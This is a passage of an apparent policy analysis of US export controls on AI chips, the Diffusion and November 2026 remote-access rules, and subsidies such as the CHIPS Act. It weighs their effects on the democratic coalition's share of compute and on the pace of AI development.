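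Better enforcement has the same side effect as a ban, because if Nvidia refuses a suspicious buyer in Singapore, it sells the chips to another buyer, who may well be American while supplies are short. Enforcement's clear advantage is that it makes existing rules work without new concessions from allies or new restrictions on honest buyers.

### What the controls have achieved

In April 2026, after a classified briefing, the chairmen of two House committees said that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Both men favour tighter controls, and outsiders can't check what officials told them.

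Public figures on compute support part of the claim. By Epoch AI's count, China received about a tenth of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022, including the Nvidia chips it bought legally. Unless China exported many chips, its factories therefore made less than a tenth of that compute, and less than a seventh of what American buyers received. American companies designed most of the rest, though TSMC in Taiwan fabricated nearly all of it.

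The controls must account for a good part of Chinese companies' small share, since those companies tried to buy 3.4 million American chips in half a year. But China's position might have been weak even without controls, because TSMC and Nvidia were far ahead in 2022.

The evidence on models makes export controls look less effective. If compute alone determined how good models were, and leading developers' compute grew fivefold a year, a country with a sixteenth as much compute would be about 21 months behind (log 16 ÷ log 5 = 1.7 years), and one with a fifth as much would be a year behind. 80,000 Hours reports a gap of only six and a half months between the best Chinese and American models, roughly a third to a half of what these ratios predict.

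The American lead is shorter than the gap in compute implies, because followers can copy methods and models, and Chinese developers also rent machines abroad that don't appear in China's total. If the effect of further cuts shrank by the same proportion, halving China's compute would lengthen the lead by roughly one and a half to three months, rather than the five months that compute alone would predict. This estimate is crude, because a national total is a poor measure of the compute available to the best Chinese laboratory. It also relies on tests that may not capture how a chip shortage affects a country's AI. A laboratory might train one excellent model and still lack the compute to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or to run thousands of copies as researchers.

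The controls may also need more time to work. Rhodium Group reported that American officials expected the gap to widen once Blackwell became the standard chip outside China, which Rhodium expected by 2026. A model released in 2026 may depend heavily on chips that its developer bought earlier. Nextgov reported that witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States but warned that access to better chips would help it.

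### Self-sufficiency and efficiency

Critics have long argued that a ban pushes China to build its own chip industry. If Alibaba can't buy H200s, it may buy chips from Huawei instead, which would give Huawei money and experience. A similar argument is made about toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. If foreign engineers stop servicing machines in China, the Chinese engineers they trained will take over the work, and the toolmakers will no longer see what the factories are doing.

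Rhodium Group found that American policymakers had already accepted this drawback by early 2025. The reply is that factory capacity and memory limit Huawei's output, not demand, so extra orders can't produce many extra chips for now. On this view, China would mostly use H200s alongside Huawei's chips rather than in place of them. The Chinese government also seems unlikely to give up its own chips just because Washington has relaxed a rule that might be tightened again next year.

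A ban on selling chips to China loses force over time without effective controls on chipmaking machines. If SMIC's yields keep rising and its machines stay in good repair, the extra orders it gets because of the ban will eventually mean more chips, and the ban will have helped pay for a competitor. The June draft of the AI Overwatch Act would require officials to assess China's chip production for 2026 and 2027, and to decide whether access to American chips would lead China to cut back its own programme. These assessments would be useful because both sides of the debate currently argue from assumption.

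The other well-known objection is that the controls failed because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Many people concluded this after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, at about 4 per cent of the price. Rhodium Group disagrees, arguing that better methods work alongside large amounts of compute, and that a company with more chips can use the same methods to train a bigger model. DeepSeek itself described its limited access to chips as a significant obstacle.

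If a chip shortage leads Chinese companies to find cheaper methods and publish them, export controls also speed up frontier AI development in the United States a little, even if no denied chip reaches an American buyer. The debate over efficiency tends to overlook this effect. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights and detailed information about its training, so American laboratories could use what it had learned. However, Chinese laboratories with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and so have fewer discoveries to publish.

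### Lost revenue and a sharper race

Huang has argued for years that American companies need to compete in China. The new bills would cost Nvidia little revenue immediately, because it has already stopped shipping H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero in August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, though weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region between August and October. The larger loss is the future business it might have had under looser rules.

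How much a chip ban costs Nvidia depends on the same shortage that determines *r*. While other buyers will take every chip, Nvidia loses little by giving up Chinese customers, and American developers speed up. If chips become plentiful, Nvidia loses sales, has less to spend on research and probably improves its chips more slowly. Supporters of the industry see that as damage, but someone who worries about the speed externality may see it as part of the benefit, so long as Chinese companies don't fill the gap. It is hard to object to a ban both because it loses Nvidia a lot of money and because it gives American laboratories more chips, since each chip withheld from China is either sold to another buyer or not sold.

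Controls may also make China try harder. Beijing has denounced the three bills as an attempt to turn trade and technology into weapons. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were looking for more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. Companies that stockpile chips or rush to rent capacity get computing power sooner than they otherwise would, so the threat of a control can briefly speed up the rival it is meant to slow. Once the control takes effect, however, a government that wants to race still needs chips.

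Politicians who justify the controls as a way to win a race may find it hard to slow American AI development later, as Forethought warned about haste in general. "Losing this race is not an option," Scott said at the December hearing, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The June draft requires the Commerce Secretary to produce a plan called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. Elizabeth Warren, one exception so far, used the same hearing to call for limits on AI development at home as well as an end to chip sales to China.

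## Controlling chips in third countries and rented compute

A company in Malaysia that buys American chips can smuggle them into China. It can also keep them and rent them out to Chinese customers, which until recently was mostly legal. The United States has written two rules to deal with this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many chips most countries could import, regardless of who used them. The Trump administration never enforced it, and in November 2026 replaced it with a rule aimed mainly at Chinese customers.

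### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published the full rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in the last week of the Biden presidency. The rule put countries into three tiers, as described in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none. All other countries were in the middle tier.

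All eighteen partners are democracies, so the top tier looked a lot like the coalition. But it left out NATO members Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, as well as India, Israel and Switzerland.

Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100 equivalents didn't count towards this cap. OpenAI alone used about 34 times the cap at the end of 2025. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the scheme to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

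Companies could get more chips by becoming trusted operators, or "validated end users". A company from a top-tier country could apply once for permission to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

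A company from a middle-tier country could apply for up to 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's cap. CSIS counts 19 conditions for trusted operators, including staff vetting, reporting of chip installations and protection of model weights. Middle-tier companies also had to show they were cutting their supply ties with China.

### A generation behind the frontier

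The caps were meant to leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to find and, according to CSIS, to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule set the frontier at models trained with 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as were used for GPT-4.

The caps alone would not have kept a determined country below that level. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that speed, 50,000 H100s can do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model at the frontier as officials defined it in January 2025. It would have fallen behind later, because its allocation was fixed until 2027 while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

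CSIS converts the cap of 50,000 H100s into newer chips and gets about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The smaller number represents the same amount of compute, so a country under the cap loses ground only relative to others.

It is uncertain how much compute the rule would have moved. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity in the United States and over three-quarters in the top tier. The industry as a whole already met the limits for American operators, so the rule would mostly have stopped compute from moving abroad later.

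Malaysia was the main exception. SemiAnalysis expected the country's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that suitable for the latest AI chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that half could power over a million H100s, more than twenty times the national cap. Oracle alone planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company over the 7 per cent limit.

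### Why the government never enforced it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected strongly in April 2025 that the quotas covered a vast range of ordinary computing products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA 2025). The allowance for small orders partly addressed this, but it didn't help a cloud company in Malaysia that wanted 20,000 chips for work of no military interest.

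CSIS was more worried about how middle-tier countries would respond. They might try to qualify for the top tier, move closer to China, or build their own adequate AI industries from freely published models. China publishes many of those models, so it could gain influence from a rule meant to contain it. The rule also encouraged publication, because it restricted exports of the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware unless their developers made them public.

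Defenders replied that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in frontier AI. CSIS thought this missed the point, because a country unlikely to succeed may still resent a foreign government forbidding it to try.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to a change of administration amid protests from industry, partners and allies. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. Nobody ever had to obey the caps, so all estimates of their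 effects are based on forecasts.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that rents compute runs its work remotely on someone else's chips. Because no chips change hands, Chinese customers who rented compute were outside the controls for years. American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its office was in Singapore. But BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service that its rules didn't cover, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

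In May 2025, BIS warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental continued, and ChinaTalk estimated that it grew to about a fifth of China's compute, with most of the machines in Johor, Malaysia. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis expected TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027.

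### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its announcement, BIS (2026) intends the rule to stop companies from using rented machines in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale interprets that credit as a sign of disagreement within the government.

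The central requirement covers foreign data centres that serve or will serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or about two dozen other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Iran and Russia. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to such a data centre if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to these companies. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

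The rule also covers intermediaries, such as a customer in Japan that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The restriction also applies after chips are delivered (National Law Review, 2026). If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to ByteDance, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips.

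Suppliers must find out how well a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. This makes it harder for a supplier to avoid the rule by not asking questions.

Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The penalty for continuing without one is "future export restrictions", which could be a serious threat to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years.

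BIS exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement. But Katten notes that the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exemption by stating that operators who serve such systems must get a licence after 90 days.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it sees a high risk of smuggling there. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the chips and their destination. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Under a separate arrangement for the UAE, some approved companies need no licence and BIS presumes it will approve most other applications, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

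The November rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, its trusted-operator scheme for data centres and its control on model weights. Exports of advanced chips to about 45 countries still need licences, mostly under older rules, but the proposed caps are gone for most of the world.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

Total processing performance (TPP), which the June draft of the AI Overwatch Act also uses, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips concerned, so a customer would reach the limit of 12,000,000 with about 760 H100s or about 200 GB300s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of 750 H100s.

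WilmerHale considers this limit low because the Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for small orders covered more than twice as much. It is certainly low for frontier work, since 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations on the same assumptions as before. Oracle's cancelled plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent involved more than a hundred times the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and work as one system. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of many unconnected operators. That would be awkward for a large training job, but it would suit inference or the small experiments that use much of developers' research compute.

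Lawyers also describe the limit differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that the limit applies to their combined access, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group. The difference matters to a large data centre with dozens of small Chinese customers.

### Caps on countries or a ban on customers

Caps on third countries centralise AI more than a ban on Chinese customers does, because they also affect local companies and American companies that build abroad. In the hypothetical world of 120 units used earlier, six units are outside both the coalition and China. Suppose three of the six are in Malaysia, where a Chinese company rents one, a Malaysian company uses one and an American developer uses one. Suppose also that coalition firms use all the machines in the coalition.

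| What happens in Malaysia | Coalition's share, by location | Coalition's share, by user | Compute available to coalition firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80.0% | 80.8% | – |
| Caps send all three units to coalition firms at home | 82.5% | 82.5% | up 2.1% |
| Chinese customer banned, American developer takes its unit | 80.0% | 81.7% | up 1.0% |
| Chinese customer banned, Malaysian firm takes its unit | 80.0% | 80.8% | unchanged |
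| Chinese customer banned, nobody builds its unit | 80.7% | 81.5% | unchanged |

The caps have the largest effect on share, especially when it is measured by where the chips are located. They also give coalition developers the most extra compute, so they speed up the frontier more than the ban does, unless a shortage of electricity at home delays the use of those chips.

A ban on Chinese customers raises the coalition's share less, and sometimes not at all. If a Malaysian firm takes over the rented machines, the coalition's share stays the same, although China's compute falls and the coalition's lead over China may grow. For someone who wants a higher share without faster development, the best result is that nobody builds the capacity. This could happen in some cases. DayOne, a data-centre company, was adding 415 megawatts in Malaysia by 2026, much of it leased to ByteDance, and might not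 have built so much without that customer.

New users are more likely to take over existing machines. If China's rented compute is 2 or 3 per cent of the world's total, and the five leading American-owned developers took all of it, they would gain about two weeks' growth at current rates. China would lose a fifth of its compute, or about seven weeks' growth. A company like ByteDance that rents heavily abroad could lose a much larger share. But other companies would probably take some of the machines, and some Chinese customers may stay because BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

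### American ownership without American soil

The exemption for US-headquartered firms gives them an advantage in the five newly restricted countries. An American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. Over time, American companies may come to own more of the compute in Malaysia, but this does not increase the coalition's compute if it is counted by location.

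This part of the new rule favours the United States but not its allies. A British or Japanese cloud company needs a licence in Malaysia, just as a Malaysian one does. Under the old Diffusion Rule, companies from all eighteen partner countries could apply for trusted-operator status on similar terms, so that rule favoured a group close to the coalition.

The exemption may also speed up American developers. Instead of waiting for a grid connection at home, they can use sites and power in Southeast Asia that might otherwise have gone to local or Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule was better designed to avoid this, since its 7 per cent limit applied to American companies too.

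US ownership doesn't exempt a data centre from the restriction on Chinese customers. An American cloud company needs a licence to rent more than the permitted amount of compute to ByteDance in Singapore. But the new licence requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. If Chinese customers moved their work there, America's share of compute by location would rise, while China would still be able to use it.

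### Objections and the question of legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend that power to remote access through cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS once seemed to think it needed a new law.

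BIS partly avoids the problem by controlling chips instead of the rental service. That looks sound for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese customers, but weaker for chips that were delivered legally years ago and are now simply rented to a new customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. If a court rejected this part of the rule, Chinese companies could keep their present rentals but would find it harder to move to newer chips.

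BIS also maintains that some past arrangements were already illegal, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services has a fair complaint.

The rule also burdens companies with no Chinese customers. Katten expects European data centres to keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, but advises their lenders to check for Chinese ownership and large resellers. The rule separately restricts shipments of advanced chips that factories make for designers the United States hasn't approved or authorised. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects this to cause immediate disruption for companies in Israel that lack approval.

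Southeast Asian governments have less reason to feel insulted than under the Diffusion Rule, because they face licences instead of a fixed national cap. But they still depend on decisions in Washington, which may be harder to predict than a published cap. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

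### The first weeks

Oracle's cancelled lease and Nvidia's new tracking requirement suggest that companies had begun to adapt by early December 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the rule came out that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Like Nvidia's tracking, these records would show where chips are but not who is using them.

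These signs of caution don't prove that Chinese rentals have fallen. Existing operators can continue without a licence until February, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer within the 90 days. If BIS lets such operators continue while they wait, slow licensing could allow Chinese customers to keep renting much of Johor's capacity well into 2027.

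## Public subsidies for chips and data centres

Subsidies raise the coalition's share of compute by paying companies to build inside the coalition, while export controls do so by denying chips to other countries. Governments subsidise chip factories, private data centres and public research computers, and they sometimes lend companies money or guarantee their loans.

### What would have happened anyway

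Additionality is the fraction of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a company would have built its data centre at home anyway, the subsidy has no effect. As the earlier worked example showed, a subsidy raises the coalition's share far more when it brings home a data centre that would have been built abroad than when it pays for one that would not have been built at all. Paying for an additional data centre also speeds up AI development.

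Suppose coalition governments subsidise six units of compute at home in the hypothetical world of 120 units, where the coalition's share would otherwise be 80 per cent.

| What firms would have done with the six units | Coalition's share, by location | Compute available to coalition firms |
|---|---|---|
| Built all six at home | 80.0% | unchanged |
| Built all six in the Gulf | 85.0% | unchanged |
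| Built none of them | 81.0% | up 6.3% |
| Built four at home, one in the Gulf and one nowhere | 81.0% | up 1.0% |

The mixed case raises the share as much as six entirely new units do, with about a sixth of the speedup, because one relocated unit accounts for most of the increase. But the government still pays for six units when the subsidy changes the outcome for only two. In general, if a subsidy costs *s* per unit and a fraction *a* of the units is additional, each additional unit costs *s*/*a*. Governments rarely know *a*, because every applicant has a reason to say it needs the money.

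### Tax breaks for data centres

Many American states exempt data centres from some taxes. Federal law also lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the first year instead of over several years. Congress made that rule permanent in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to estimate what these breaks are worth to a 100-megawatt American data centre, which has a total value of about $10 billion.

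| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| First-year deduction ends | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

The first-year deduction is worth so little because it mainly changes when a company pays tax, not how much. Electricity matters more, but if doubling the price costs $441 million, free electricity would be worth only about the same amount, or 4 to 5 per cent of the site's value. (Cheap power is worth more in Britain, where industrial prices are about three times as high, which gives the discounts in its AI Growth Zones somewhat more force.)

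Subsidies must be very large to change where companies build. Chips and other computer equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, and their price is similar everywhere. Land accounts for about 1 per cent. The income from the chips has the largest effect on a site's value. In the model, a lasting 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent, or $850 million, to that value, more than the state tax incentives and free electricity combined.

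The cost of each gigawatt attracted rises further if the subsidy also goes to data centres that would have been built in the United States anyway. Before the war with Iran, the UAE's advantage over the United States in the model was about $350 million per 100 megawatts, or $3.5 billion per gigawatt. If American firms would build 70 gigawatts at home without a subsidy, and $3.5 billion per gigawatt would bring home another five planned for the UAE, subsidising every site would cost the government about $260 billion. That is more than $50 billion for each gigawatt attracted, compared with the $30 billion that Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is expected to cost to build.

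The other $245 billion would still have some effect, because companies could spend some of it on more chips. A badly targeted subsidy may therefore do more to speed up frontier AI development than to increase the share of it that takes place in the United States and allied democracies.

State tax breaks also mostly move projects from one state to another, which leaves the coalition's share unchanged. A better deal in Ohio, for example, mostly attracts projects from Virginia. Each state has a reason to keep its exemption even if the country gains little from these exemptions. Ending them all at once would have a larger effect, since it would roughly double the UAE's pre-war advantage.

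### India's tax holiday

India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators that serve customers around the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save the owner of an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier would. The holiday was not yet in effect when they published their rankings in June 2026, so the rankings use India's ordinary tax rate. On optimistic assumptions, the holiday could move India from fifth place to above the United States.

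American companies would still owe American taxes on their worldwide profits, so some of the tax India gives up might go to the US government. India would also commit itself for two decades to an industry whose future profits nobody can predict. Building a year faster would lift India to second place in the rankings, probably at a lower cost to its treasury. The Carnegie researchers add that if AI investment turns out to be a bubble, faster approvals would put less public money at risk than tax breaks.

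India is a democracy but not a formal American ally, so it is debatable whether a data centre there counts towards the coalition's share. The tax holiday could draw projects away from Finland or Texas as easily as from Abu Dhabi.

### The CHIPS Act's grants

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the main American subsidy for making chips. It provided $39 billion for factories and their suppliers and $11 billion for research, and created a tax credit for investment in chip factories. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

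By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The department had paid out only $13.1 billion by April, including $7.9 billion to Intel. Most companies get their money as they reach agreed milestones, which is why payments trail awards. The department has also cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards.

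About 59 per cent of the factory money awarded by January 2025 was for the most advanced processors and 20 per cent for advanced memory, and AI systems need both. The nine projects added since then have much less to do with AI. They include a rare-earth mine in Texas, magnet factories, and plants for chips that control electric power.

Several of the large factories are late. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers. Micron has moved the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030. Intel has postponed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing its own needs and market demand.

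The promise of a subsidy seems to have caused some of the early delays. Samsung and TSMC both put back their timetables while they waited for their awards, and TSMC gave uncertainty about the money as one reason. Demand from AI companies has since shortened timetables, and TSMC has reportedly brought production at its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027.

### The tax credit

For most companies, the tax credit is worth more than the grants. It now pays back 35 per cent of what a company invests in factories for chips or chipmaking equipment, in cash if the company doesn't owe enough tax. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, an analysis by the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the official cost at over $70 billion under current law, nearly three times the original forecast. It estimates that a permanent credit could cost between $125 billion and $325 billion over ten years.

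The same analysis argues that companies would probably have made most of these investments anyway. If only half of the investment happens because of the subsidy, each extra dollar invested costs taxpayers 70 cents. If the share is below 35 per cent, the government spends more than a dollar for each extra dollar invested.

The best evidence that the act had some effect comes from employment. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) estimates that the act added 110 or 180 jobs in each affected county, depending on the method, and about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry nationally. The paper found mixed evidence on whether total employment and output in those counties rose. Jobs gained in Arizona may be offset by jobs lost in Taiwan, so the study can't show whether the world will have more chips.

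However, two of the largest recipients, TSMC and Micron, enlarged their American plans in 2025 until their awards were less than 4 per cent of their planned investment. Micron received another $275 million for expanding, but TSMC's award did not grow. Grants that small are unlikely to have decided whether the companies expanded. The tax credit and President Trump's threat of tariffs on imported chips may also have influenced them.

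The Commerce Department has tried to find out which companies need help. For 27 of the first 40 projects, it signed profit-sharing agreements that require a company to hand over part of any profit above a set level. GAO says these were meant to discourage applicants from forecasting low profits to get larger grants. The department has since dropped two of the agreements. For materials and equipment projects, it now also considers whether a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States. It should have applied that as a separate test to the big chip factories too, since they got most of the money.

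According to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*, a company must start construction by 31 December 2026 to qualify for the credit. It can do this either by doing significant physical work, such as pouring foundations, or by spending at least 5 per cent of the cost. It then has up to ten years to finish, so the deadline encourages companies to start building soon but not to make chips sooner.

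On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years, according to the South Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). Congress could pass an extension as part of the government funding deal it needs by 11 December. But The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) warns that Democrats, who gained seats in the midterm elections, may prefer to negotiate after they take the majority.

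### Why factories differ from data centres

Data centre subsidies affect where chips run, while factory subsidies affect where companies make them. A chip made in Arizona can still be used in Abu Dhabi if export rules allow it. Most of the advanced production that the CHIPS Act aims to attract would otherwise be in Taiwan or South Korea, which are both democracies. In normal times, moving it to the United States changes neither the coalition's share of compute nor the pace of AI.

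The CHIPS Act's main benefit would come in a crisis. If China blockaded Taiwan, the coalition would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while China's own factories could keep running. American factories would protect both the coalition's share of frontier AI development and its rate of progress. The Act can therefore be seen as insurance, which a government could reasonably buy even if it expected no change in that share before a crisis.

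The subsidies take years to provide this insurance. TSMC's first Arizona factory was due to start mass production three years after Congress passed the act, and the last milestone in the grant agreements is in 2033. Projects that start construction this month could open as late as 2036 and still claim the tax credit. Until the new factories open, the credit can do little to make AI chips cheaper or more plentiful.

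After that, the effect on pace depends on whether the American factories replace foreign ones or add to them. TSMC has also been expanding in Taiwan. Revelio Labs' *Is the Chips Act Achieving Its Objectives?* (2025), an analysis of job advertisements by a workforce-data company, found that Taiwan's share of job openings at the act's main beneficiaries was growing. Job advertisements are a poor guide to factory output, but this suggests that TSMC has not simply moved its growth to Arizona.

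If subsidised factories do raise world supply, they are a poor way to gain share. Suppose they add 12 units of chips to the world's 120. If buyers divide the new chips in the present proportions, the coalition's share stays at 80 per cent and everyone has 10 per cent more compute. If export controls keep all 12 units from China, the coalition's share rises to about 81.3 per cent, but its compute grows by nearly 12 per cent.

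Tariffs are the other way to bring factories to the United States, and President Trump said in 2025 that he preferred them to the CHIPS Act. But a tariff on servers makes American data centres more expensive, as the Carnegie figures show, so a government could tax the same industry it subsidises. The administration has avoided this so far by exempting chips for American data centres from the tariffs it introduced in January 2026.

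### Public research computing

The European Union plans up to five AI Gigafactories, large computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest. A year later the Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals, and nobody had started construction. OpenAI's site in Abilene, by contrast, got its first chips in June 2025 and had about 100,000 running by December.

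Five Gigafactories filled with H100s would equal about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as counted by Stanford HAI. Newer chips would raise that figure several times, but the rest of the world's stock is growing too. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, each year of delay could cut the Gigafactories' eventual share by more than half.

While chips are scarce, the Gigafactories would mostly use chips that would otherwise go to American companies. As with the bridge powers' proposed joint project, the coalition's share would barely change and the frontier might slow slightly. It is also uncertain how much of the investment would happen without the subsidies, since the French company Mistral has invested billions in data centres in France and Sweden without waiting for the Gigafactories.

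The American counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform for research with AI. Because the mission's purpose is scientific discovery, it affects the frontier mainly through the chips it uses and any methods that AI companies adopt from it. Its machines are already on federal sites or would be installed there anyway, so its effect on the coalition's share is probably very small.

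Governments could reserve time on public computers for AI safety research, which needs a lot of compute but brings in little revenue. Chips used this way would stay in the coalition without training a larger commercial model.

### Loans and guarantees

The CHIPS Act lets the government make or guarantee up to $75 billion in loans. Under a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, which makes borrowing cheaper and costs the public nothing unless the borrower defaults. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had lent $6.8 billion to three companies, none of them an AI developer.

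AI companies have shown interest in similar help. OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might back the financing of AI chips, but said after criticism that the company wasn't asking for this. Guarantees would matter little to Google or Microsoft, which can pay for data centres from their profits. But the Carnegie paper cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that such profits will cover only about half of the $2.9 trillion companies will spend on data centres through 2029, so the rest must come from lenders and other investors.

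A loan guarantee for projects that lenders had refused would lead to construction that would probably not happen otherwise, so it could speed AI up more than most tax breaks do. It would have the largest effect in a downturn, when investors' doubts would otherwise slow construction. It would also give the government a financial reason to keep AI companies growing, because the public would pay for their defaults.

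### Attaching conditions

Governments could attach conditions to a subsidy so that it raises the coalition's share of frontier AI development while speeding up that development less. The CHIPS Act already requires companies to spend the money in the United States, excludes firms under the control of "foreign entities of concern", and bars recipients from significantly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The last condition works like an export control, because it holds back a rival without adding to the coalition's compute. The Commerce Department can also demand its money back if a company misses the final deadline for a project.

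None of these conditions covers the safety of AI models, since chipmakers don't train them. The federal deduction for data-centre equipment goes to the companies that train models, but it has no safety conditions. The Biden administration did ask for model testing and security in its order on federal land, but the order offered companies no money.

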